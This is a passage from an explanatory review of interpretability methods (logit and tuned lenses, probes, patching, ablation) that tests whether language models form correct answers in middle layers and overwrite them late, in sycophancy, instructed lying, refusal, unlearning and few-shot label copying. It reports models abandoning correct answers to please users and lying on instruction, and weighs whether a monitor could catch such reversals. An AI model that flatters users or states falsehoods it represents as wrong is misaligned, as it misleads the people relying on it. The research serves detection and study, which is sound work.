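# Late-layer overwriting in refusal, sycophancy, lying and unlearning

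## How a language model's answer forms, and how researchers read it

Late-layer overwriting is the hypothesis that some wrong answers arise when a language model's middle layers reach the correct answer and its last layers replace it before the model outputs any text. Researchers have looked for this pattern in sycophancy, lying, refusal and unlearning.

A small case from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, shows what needs explaining. Their science questions offer four options each, and in one of them the correct option is (D), helium. Asked plainly, the model picks (D). When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model picks (B), hydrogen. The network and the question are the same in both runs, and the prompt has gained one sentence. (Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model reverses itself in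 this way, so the case illustrates the behaviour and is no guide to how common it is.)

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe one such reversal, in which an assistant correctly names John Donne as the author of the poem "Song" but treats it as Sylvia Plath's after the user does. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-PaLM models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt contained no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time, but the models tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. Wei and colleagues write that the models agree despite knowing better. Their evidence is the models' performance on the prompts without an opinion, which shows only that the network can produce the right answer. It doesn't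 show whether the right answer was also present during the run that ended in the wrong one, or whether later layers then replaced it.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, names two possible accounts of why a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Under "blind agreement", the model does not separate the user's mistaken beliefs from correct ones. Under "registered-but-overridden", it detects the error with the same circuitry it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. Better training would have to supply the missing ability in the first case, whereas in the second a warning signal already exists and a monitor might be able to read it. Another possibility is that the user's opinion steers the model before any answer has formed.

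### From text to the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in one version of Llama, Meta's family of open models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers.

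Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of heads that work in parallel, and each head can move information to the current position from earlier tokens but not later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads across all its layers. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

Both parts add their result to the vector they received. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

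$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The plus sign limits what "overwriting" can mean here. A later layer can take away what an earlier one wrote only by adding something that cancels or outweighs it, and traces of the earlier contribution may survive elsewhere in the same vector.

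After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the output matrix. This matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary, so the product is one score, called a logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model does this at every position, but for a question with a short answer, the last position of the prompt is the one that matters, because the prediction there becomes the first token of the reply.

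Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of work because a researcher can end the prompt just before the letter and compare the logits of A, B, C and D instead of grading free text. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one letter against the other. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the letter with the highest logit is the one a model would write. The two agreed at least 98.5% of the time in 13 versions of open models, apart from two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

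### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The output matrix normally comes into play once, after the last layer. A blog post of 2020 applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2 as well and found readable guesses there, which drew closer to the final prediction from layer to layer. This is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues derive it from the full computation. Seen from layer $\ell$, the final logits are

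$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)\,W_U$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is its output matrix. The lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

The remaining layers do add something, even on average, which is one reason raw readings from early layers can mislead. Later layers may come to depend on a constant contribution that the lens leaves out. The network may also represent the same feature in different directions at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, and the output matrix then decodes the early version incorrectly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they found that the lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21.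 At most layers its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, because it systematically favoured some tokens over others. By comparison, the same kind of difference between the outputs of a very small model and a much larger one from the same family was 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

These faults complicate the search for overwritten answers. If the lens happens to favour the letter D at layer 12, every question whose correct answer is D will seem to show an early correct answer that later disappears. Researchers can guard against this by rotating the order of the options or by reading the same layer in a second run without the opinion.

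The tuned lens repairs part of the problem with a small correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's way of writing features into the one that the output matrix expects, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the layers still to come. To train them, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and run ordinary text through it. They then adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens distribution at layer $\ell$ comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

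$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(f_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_{>\ell}(h_\ell)$ is what the rest of the network makes of $h_\ell$. The training never uses correct answers, so the lens has no chance to learn facts that the model lacks.

The lens does learn to anticipate the model's output, though, so the choice of training text matters. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained their lenses on a general text collection. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, trained one lens on multiple-choice prompts and another on open-ended ones. A lens trained only on the kind of prompt under study could learn to predict the final answer directly from an early cue, such as the letter the user favours, which would make the answer seem to form earlier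 than it does.

Both lenses can miss information that affects the answer. The logit lens shows only what Chen and colleagues call "output-ready" information, which lies along the directions the output matrix reads. For example, the residual stream could encode that the user prefers the second option, and this could decide the answer without appearing in the logit lens until a later layer converts it into a "B". The tuned lens can pick up some of what the logit lens misses, but it can also only express information as a prediction of the next token.

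The way researchers scale the readings also affects how the plots look. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rescales the four letter logits at each layer so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. On a single question, this makes a trivial gap look as large as a decisive one, and the resulting noise shrinks only when the readings are averaged over many questions. Chen and colleagues instead turn the four logits into probabilities, which stay near 0.25 until the logits differ substantially. On such plots, the curves for the correct and wrong answers typically stay close together through the early layers and then separate. The layer after which they separate is called the critical layer.

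### Probes and directions

A linear probe can test for properties that have no token of their own. A researcher records a vector of activations (such as the residual stream at one layer or the output of one head) on many examples and labels each example true or false. The researcher then fits a weight for every number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The probe scores a new prompt by computing the same weighted sum on its activations.

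There is a simpler recipe that needs no fitting. Average the activations in each of two groups and subtract one average from the other. Epifantsev and colleagues obtain a refusal direction in this way, from prompts that a model refused and prompts that it did not:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \text{mean}_{\text{refused}}\,h^{(\ell)} - \text{mean}_{\text{answered}}\,h^{(\ell)}$$

Pandey builds a truth direction from true and false statements, and a sycophancy direction from prompts in which the user's opinion is right or wrong. A difference in means reflects everything that distinguishes the two groups, including wording and topic, so Pandey uses the same template within each contrast and different facts for each direction.

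Researchers usually grade such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two sycophantic runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary runs score 0.6 and 0.1. The sycophantic run scores higher in three of the four possible sycophantic-ordinary pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked, so a detector with a high AUROC still needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

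A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can rely on features that play no part in the model's own performance. In the helium case, the prompt contains the word "Helium", so finding helium in the residual stream would prove little. Even a probe that detects "helium is the correct option" might be detecting information that no later layer uses. To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect on the output.

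### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations from the first. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one position with the stored activation from the same layer and position. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that can change the answer.

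Chen and colleagues put the size of such an effect on a common scale. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the answer the model gives to the plain prompt minus the logit of the answer it gives under the altered prompt. The effect of a patch from the plain run into the altered one is then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain answer. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), recommends logit differences for this purpose because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

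The direction of copying also determines what a patch tests. Copying an activation from the plain run into the run with the opinion tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore helium. Copying in the reverse direction tests whether the plain run's own activation was necessary to produce helium. The two results can differ, and neither establishes that a component is the only route to the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common step from "patching this set changes the behaviour" to "this set is the mechanism", since other pathways may have the same effect. Patches near the end of the network call for particular caution. After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position fully determines the output, so copying it copies the answer, and a successful patch there is no evidence of how the answer formed.

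Ablation removes a component instead of replacing it with an informative alternative. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the main variants, which set the activation to zero, to its average, to random values, or to its value on some other input. Setting it to zero is the crudest variant, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation and may fail for that reason alone. Researchers ablate a direction by subtracting the residual stream's component along it, which gives $h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$, where $h$ is the residual stream's activation and $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. Epifantsev and colleagues also ablate randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to make sure that an effect does not come from general damage. If ablating a head has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may compensate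 for the missing one.

Belrose and colleagues used ablation to test the tuned lens. They identified the directions in the model's hidden state that most influence the lens's readings, then erased them. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the layer they report in detail. This is decent evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, though any single reading could still be wrong.

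### The four behaviours, and untruthful versus dishonest answers

Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer to agree with what the user says or wants. The pressure to agree can appear in the prompt with the question, as in the helium example, or come after the model's first answer. Sharma and colleagues reproduce an exchange of the second kind, in which GPT-4 named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then switched to India after the user doubted its answer.

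A deliberate falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because of an instruction, a role or its training, when it would otherwise give the true answer. In the simplest experiments, researchers instruct the model to say something false and compare that run with a matched honest run.

Refusal means declining a request, often with a stock opening such as "I cannot". The competing outputs are an answer and a refusal, so refusal may not involve a wrong answer replacing a right one.

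Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from an already trained model, such as facts useful for making weapons. It may erase the knowledge or only keep it from reaching the output. Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work that used the logit lens to help recover some of it.

An answer is untruthful if it is factually wrong, and dishonest if it contradicts what the model itself represents as true. A model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it gives an untruthful answer, but not a dishonest one. If the same model is told to lie and states the opposite of the misconception, its answer is dishonest even though it is correct.

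The answer "hydrogen" is untruthful regardless of what happened inside the network. Showing that it is also dishonest requires evidence that the network represented it as wrong during the same run. Pandey uses "lying" in a similarly limited sense, for a linear signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. Such a signal doesn't show that an answer was overwritten, because the network could represent hydrogen as wrong without helium ever having been the top candidate.

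## What counts as overwriting an answer

"Hydrogen" counts as an overwritten answer only if helium was ahead earlier in the same run. Researchers often use the word "override" more loosely. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) write that a model which answers correctly without a persuasive text and incorrectly with it "must have been overridden somewhere internally". By that usage, every changed answer is an override, so the term no longer distinguishes between the ways an answer can change.

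A stricter definition has three conditions:

1. At some layer of the run that ends wrong, the correct answer leads its competitors in an output-ready form.
2. By the last layer, a wrong answer has overtaken it.
3. An intervention on components that come after the lead brings the correct answer back.

The correct answer's earlier lead has to be large enough and last long enough to distinguish it from noise, since noise could put the correct letter on top at any of 32 layers. Two existing thresholds give an idea of scale, though both measure the wrong answer's lead over the correct one. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, showed a model wrong answers from three other models and looked for a gap of more than 0.03 over at least three consecutive layers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a hint to medical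 questions, such as the opinion of a "Board-Certified Physician", and looked for a probability gap of at least 0.05 that lasts to the end of the network. Any run that ends with the hinted answer 0.05 ahead meets Joswin and colleagues' threshold, even if the correct answer never led. A test for an override would apply the same kind of threshold to the correct answer's earlier lead.

The third condition depends heavily on the choice of intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that a component copied from a clean run at layer N has received clean input from all earlier layers, so a successful patch may import an answer that the pressured run never computed. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, copying in the clean run's residual stream at any layer from 18 onwards restored 96.8% of the correct answer's lost probability. This suggests that the pressure had taken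 effect by layer 18, but the copied vector already held the correct answer. Joswin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. At one layer, they added the difference between a question's hinted and plain activations to the plain run, which switched 63–82% of the answers to the hinted letter. That sum equals the hinted activation, so they too were copying the whole state at that position.

Ablating a late component is more informative, because it brings in nothing from another run. If the correct answer returns, the pressured run already had what it needed to produce it. But the component must come after the point where the correct answer was leading. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) reduced instructed lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes by zeroing 12 of a model's 1,024 heads, but they searched for those heads across all layers. Their result shows that these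 heads matter for lying, but not that any of them reversed an earlier lead. A failed ablation doesn't rule out an override, because backup components can compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, according to one estimate cited by Heimersheim and Nanda.

It also matters which answer gains probability when an intervention weakens the wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features, and reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their average values on clean prompts. The wrong answer lost 21.9 percentage points of probability, but the correct answer gained only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. The intervention weakened the wrong answer, but this does little to show that a correct answer had been overwritten.

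### One question worked two ways

In the helium question, the correct option is D and the user favours B. The model can wrongly answer B in two ways. In an override, D has the highest logit at some layer, but B overtakes it in a later one. In pre-emption, the user's sentence steers the model before an answer forms, so D never has the highest logit.

Two measures turn the four letter logits at a layer into something a researcher can plot. The restricted softmax, which Chen and colleagues use, converts them into probabilities as if the four letters were the only possible outputs:

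$$P(x) = \frac{e^{l_x}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}+e^{l_C}+e^{l_D}}$$

where $l_x$ is the logit of letter $x$. Wang and colleagues use what they call the Decision Score:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits at that layer. The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-9}$ and only prevents division by zero.

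| Run and layer | Logits A, B, C, D | Softmax of D | Softmax of B | Decision Score of D | Decision Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions, layer 8 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Override, layer 20 | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pre-emption, layer 20 | 1, 3, 1, 2 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both versions, layer 32 | 1, 5, 1, 3 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

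For the override at layer 20, the exponentials of the four logits are about 2.7, 7.4, 2.7 and 54.6. They sum to 67.4, so D's share is 54.6 / 67.4 = 0.81. The Decision Score of B at the same layer is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33.

The restricted softmax distinguishes the two versions. D goes from 0.25 to 0.81 to 0.12 in the override, and from 0.25 to 0.22 to 0.12 in the pre-emption. But the Decision Score of D starts at 1 and ends at 0.5 in both. At layer 8 the four logits are within 0.03 of one another, which amounts to no preference, yet the Decision Score still gives D a 1 because it gives 1 to whichever option is highest. Treating that 1 as a real lead would lead someone to find an override in the pre-emption version too.

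Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, but it also changes the baseline. If the model has no preference, each option is highest about as often as it is lowest, so its average Decision Score is roughly 0.5. The corresponding baseline for the restricted softmax is 0.25. An average Decision Score of 0.5 for the correct answer in the early layers is therefore no better than guessing.

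The restricted softmax can also mislead because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If the four letters together held only 0.1% of the full probability at layer 20, D would still score 0.81 on the restricted measure, but its probability over the full vocabulary would be 0.08%. Any bias the lens has towards particular letters also affects both measures.

A simple way to look for a reversal is to subtract the correct answer's probability from the probability of the model's final answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) use this gap in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study how models miscount letters in words. Computed here over only the four answer letters, the gap rises from −0.70 at layer 20 to +0.74 at layer 32 in the override, and the change of sign marks the reversal. In the pre-emption, it is already +0.39 at layer 20. Datta and colleagues also use the correct answer's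 logit minus the average logit of its two strongest competitors, but this measure is less suited to showing which answer is ahead. If the logits of A and C were 0 instead of 1 in the pre-emption at layer 20, it would be +0.5 even though B was ahead of D.

The example also shows what different interventions can establish. Ignoring the final normalisation, the layers after 20 add 3 to B and subtract 1 from D in the override, and D wins without those contributions. In the pre-emption, they add 2 to B and 1 to D, and B still wins by 3 to 2 without them. Copying in the layer-20 residual stream from a plain run, where D leads, would probably produce D in both versions, so this patch can't distinguish them. Ablation can also mislead. Removing only the late contributions to B would leave B and D tied at 3 in the pre-emption, and with slightly different numbers D would win. So even when ablation produces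 the correct answer, showing an override also requires evidence that this answer had led earlier.

### Four patterns that resemble an override

Pre-emption is probably the easiest to mistake for an override, since the model is competent and the pressure plainly changes its answer. Chen and colleagues find that a stated opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, as pre-emption requires. Joswin and colleagues tried to avoid this by placing the hint after the question and the options, so that it would act "on an already activated model state". This order protects the question and option tokens, which can't attend to later text. But the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, which comes after the hint and can attend to it from the first layer on, so the hint can still arrive there before any answer does.

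A probe may also find knowledge that never becomes output-ready. Pandey's signal that a statement is wrong is one candidate, and Sun and colleagues provide another. In their experiments, linear probes on the option tokens could separate the correct option from the one that the persuasive text promoted. They then trained a small correction to how a few attention heads read those tokens, and accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models. The tokens therefore held usable information, but it may have reflected only which option the text had promoted, rather than which one was true. In either case, the finding doesn't show that the correct answer was in the lead at the final position.

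The opposite inference, that an answer has been erased because a probe fails to find it, has a similar weakness. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to name the correct letter on plain runs and applied them to hinted runs. On questions where the model had switched to the physician's answer, accuracy dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the crossover, and they conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret such a drop more carefully. A fall towards 0.25, the chance level for four options, would suggest that the signal had degraded, whereas a fall below 0.25 means that the wrong letter now occupies the directions the probe learned for the correct one. Even so, accuracy depends only on the probe's top letter. In the last row of the table, D is still seven times as probable as A or C, but a probe that picked the top letter would never pick D.

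Sometimes a gap between two sets of runs narrows without reversing, as in Pandey's layer-by-layer readings. Pandey takes prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion and sorts them by whether the model agreed. At each layer, Pandey takes the average log-odds in favour of the correct response when the model disagreed and subtracts the same average when it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B this difference peaks at 20.1 in layer 19 and falls to 8.9 at the output. In Mistral-7B it falls from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey describes this as the classic pattern of a model that detects an error and then overrides the detection.

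That reading doesn't follow from the numbers. The difference compares two groups of runs, so a positive value means only that the log-odds of the correct response are higher in one group than in the other. Suppose the log-odds averaged +12 when the model disagreed with the user and −8 when it agreed, and that they later became +5 and −4. The difference would shrink from 20 to 9, close to the Gemma figures, even though the agreeing runs favoured the wrong response throughout. To show an override, Pandey would have to report the agreeing runs separately and show that their log-odds changed sign. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is largest at the final layer, so there is no drop to explain.

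Finally, the decisive change may happen at an earlier token position instead of in a later layer. Sun and colleagues trace one such route in detail. They placed the persuasive text before the answer options, and found that attention heads in relatively early layers read its keywords and alter a one-dimensional feature on the option tokens. A few heads in the middle layers then look back from the last position, attend to whichever option has the highest value of this feature, and copy it. In Llama-3 one head does most of this work. When Sun and colleagues gave it the attention pattern from the clean run and left everything else about it alone, the correct option gained 42 percentage points of probability on average, against 47 when they replaced its whole output. The residual stream at the last position had shown little sign of any option before this head acted, so the wrong answer seems to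 be the first to arrive there. (With Joswin and colleagues' prompts this particular route would be closed, because their options come before the hint.)

Huan and colleagues report something similar for instructed lies. The model begins computing the lie at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and its reply, and the result reaches the last position around layer 13. A lens plot of only the last position would omit most of this process.

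### Why a plain run cannot settle the question

Much of the evidence for overriding compares a run without pressure to one with pressure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses a question only if the model "demonstrably knows" the answer, meaning that it gives that answer under a neutral prompt. Kumarappan and Mujoo keep a question only if the correct answer has a probability above 0.8 without pressure. These filters remove questions that the model couldn't have answered anyway, but like Wei and colleagues' prompts without an opinion, they test the model on a different input from the pressured prompt.

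Suppose we add a plain run to the invented example, with logits of 1, 1, 1, 4 at layer 20 and 1, 1, 1, 6 at layer 32. D's restricted probability is then 0.87 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 32, compared with 0.22 and 0.12 in the pre-emption version. D never has a lead in the pre-emption version, but a plot of both runs could easily suggest that the user's opinion had suppressed the correct answer, because the two curves for D start together at 0.25 and then move far apart. Wang and colleagues describe their own curves in much the same way, with the correct answer never becoming strongly preferred once the user has stated an opinion, although their title refers to truth being overridden.

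The same confusion can arise without a lens. Sun and colleagues plot the output of their main head in Llama-3 and find four clusters, one per answer option. They report that successful persuasion causes a sharp jump from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's. This jump is between two runs of the same question, one clean and one persuasive. Within the persuasive run, the head writes to the last position once, and it already writes the promoted option.

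The comparison is even weaker for unlearning because the "plain" run usually comes from the model before unlearning, so the two runs differ in their weights as well as their results. If the original model gave the correct answer, that is not evidence that the unlearned model still forms that answer in its middle layers.

### The argument for a shared signature

If overriding were common to sycophancy, deliberate falsehood, refusal and unlearning, a monitor might be able to watch for the reversal itself and ignore what caused it. The argument runs as follows:

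1. In runs that end wrong, the correct answer first forms in the middle layers.
2. Later layers reverse it.
3. This happens in all four behaviours.
4. Honest processing does not look the same.
5. Therefore, one detector could catch all four.

Pandey comes closest to making this case, claiming that sycophancy, instructed lying and the evaluation of false statements rely on the same attention heads. The claim doesn't cover refusal or unlearning.

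The claim that the correct answer forms would fail if, in runs that end in a wrong answer, the correct answer led no more often than chance predicts. The other wrong options help estimate how often a lead arises by chance. In the helium case, nothing in the prompt favours A or C, so if they take a clear early lead about as often as D does, D's lead is probably noise. Failing to find a lead with the logit lens alone would be weaker evidence against the claim, because middle layers may write the answer in directions that the output matrix doesn't read. Feng and colleagues chose the tuned lens for this reason. If neither lens found a lead, the claim would be much harder to defend.

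Even when a correct answer forms, later layers may not reverse it. The claim of a late reversal would be wrong if the correct answer's lead only shrank, or if ablating the later components, including likely backups, never restored that answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute nearly all the damage from peer pressure to layers 14 to 18 of a 32-layer model, and find the wrong answer ahead from layer 17. In the same model, Chen and colleagues' letter readings stay near chance until layer 16. Judging by the logit lens, a correct answer therefore has very few layers in which to take the lead first.

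The claim that all four behaviours share the pattern is the easiest to disprove, since a single exception is enough. Refusal is an obvious place to look for an exception, because it isn't clear whether the answer or the refusal should count as correct. Even if only sycophancy and lying shared the pattern, a narrower detector might still work for those two.

Late reversals in ordinary processing would undermine the claim that honest runs look different. Researchers have already found some possible cases. Datta and colleagues find late components that suppress correct letter counts, where there is no reason to deceive, and Huan and colleagues see last-layer changes in the top reading during truthful answers as well as lies. Earlier work on "overthinking", which Pandey cites as a precedent, concerns models that copy false labels from examples in their prompts.

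A further problem is that a monitor doesn't have the answer key. In the invented override, D leads at layer 20 but B leads at the end. Suppose that on another question B leads first and D, the correct answer, replaces it in the later layers. The monitor would register a change of leader in both cases. For the reversal to be a useful warning, changes from right to wrong would have to differ from changes from wrong to right in some way that the monitor could measure without the answer key.

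Even if the first four claims held, the conclusion would also require the reversal to appear in a form that one detector could recognise across different behaviours and types of prompt. Free text makes this harder because it has no fixed set of four answer letters to track. The direct test is to train a detector on some of the behaviours and try it on another that it has never seen. An AUROC near 0.5, or frequent alarms on honest answers, would count against the conclusion. A successful detector wouldn't prove the argument right, because it might be responding to the user's stated opinion or to a general signal that a statement is false, and either could be present in a run where the correct answer never led.

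## False examples in the prompt, and harmless tasks with the same late change

The idea that a language model's late layers can spoil a correct answer goes back to *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models worked examples with false labels, but no user opinion or instruction to lie. The middle layers often classified a new text more accurately than the final output did. They called this "overthinking", a term from earlier work on stopping neural networks early to save time.

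### Copying false labels from examples

The experiment used few-shot classification, in which the prompt shows several labelled examples and then a new text for the model to label. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt and all consistently wrong in the other, so that every business story might be labelled "Sci/Tech" and every science story "World". Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets that included sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Most prompts could hold up to 40 examples.

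With 40 examples, false labels lowered the average accuracy of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, by 28 percentage points. The model was copying the false pattern, not just making more errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that fit the pattern about twice as often as it had without examples.

Halawi and colleagues then read the answer at each layer with the logit lens. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, but after the critical layer it kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. All 11 models were more accurate on average when stopped at an earlier layer, including three that had been trained to follow instructions.

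To explain the fall, Halawi and colleagues looked for a variant of the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Their "false induction heads" match categories instead of tokens. In a toy task with plants, sports and animals, such a head handles "beet" by attending to the labels of "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". If those labels all say "sport", the head makes "sport" more likely. They scored each head $h$ by

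$$PM^h = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention from the new input $x$ to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

Halawi and colleagues used only the toy task to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The chosen heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random sets of heads was about zero. Because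 the heads were chosen on a toy task but also affected results on real ones, they probably do something fairly general.

### How far overthinking meets the three conditions

Halawi and colleagues also removed whole groups of components after layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, and layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The average accuracies with false labels are given below in per cent, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

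| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without any late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

For GPT-J, there is quite good evidence that the correct answer is ahead at first and is then overtaken. The last column gives the logit lens accuracy at layer 16, and the first gives the output accuracy for the same runs. Accuracy falls from 47.7% to 37.4%, so at least one run in ten went from right to wrong after layer 16. Much of the sycophancy evidence lacks this kind of comparison within runs.

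Halawi and colleagues counted a two-label answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median for that dataset, to correct for a bias towards one label. An answer could therefore count as right even if the correct label was less probable than the other one. Without the correction, accuracy still fell in the late layers on a majority of datasets, although on some of them the early layers did no better than guessing.

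Accuracy could also fall if the model never formed a correct answer, because it could be guessing at layer 16 and copying false labels by the output. Halawi and colleagues checked this on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no meaning outside the prompt. Accuracy fell in the late layers with both sets of labels, but early accuracy was above chance only with "Positive" and "Negative". So the early layers contained correct answers in the original task, but the A/B version shows that a late fall in accuracy isn't enough to establish this.

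Stopping the model early is the same measurement as the lens reading, so it isn't separate evidence. Removing only the late attention heads is a separate test, because the late MLPs still run. This restored GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, almost exactly its accuracy at layer 16.

GPT-J therefore seems to meet all three conditions in a minority of runs. Even in those runs, late layers explain only part of the lost accuracy. With correct labels, its accuracy at layer 16 was 64.0%, so 16 of the 28 lost points were already missing at that depth, though some of those could come from reversals between layers 13 and 16. In GPT-NeoX, the gain from stopping early was smaller than the standard error, and removing the late heads didn't help. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell in 10 of 15 phrasings of the film-review task.

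It is also debatable whether the final answer is wrong. Forty examples that consistently label business stories "Sci/Tech" could be read as instructions to use a new labelling scheme, and a model that follows them is arguably answering correctly.

### Adding one to an ordinary sum

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which the model is clearly meant to follow the examples. The prompt reads 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=, and the intended continuation is 7. All six models they tested learned the pattern to some extent, and two were nearly perfect after eight examples. Ye and colleagues treat this task and the false-label task as the same kind of problem, $z = f(g(x))$. The first step, $g$, is addition or classification, and the second, $f$, adds one or swaps the labels.

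They worked out the mechanism mainly in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, using path patching. This is a form of activation patching in which the copied activation can affect only a chosen later part of the network. They propose the following account:

1. At the "=" in 1+1=, the model computes the ordinary sum and expects a 2.
2. The next token is a 3. Heads at that position attend back to the "=" and register the mismatch.
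3. At the final "=", the model computes 6. Six "function induction" heads, in layers 25 to 39, attend to the answers in the earlier examples and write the instruction to add one.
4. Four heads in the last two layers help combine the results, and the output becomes 7.

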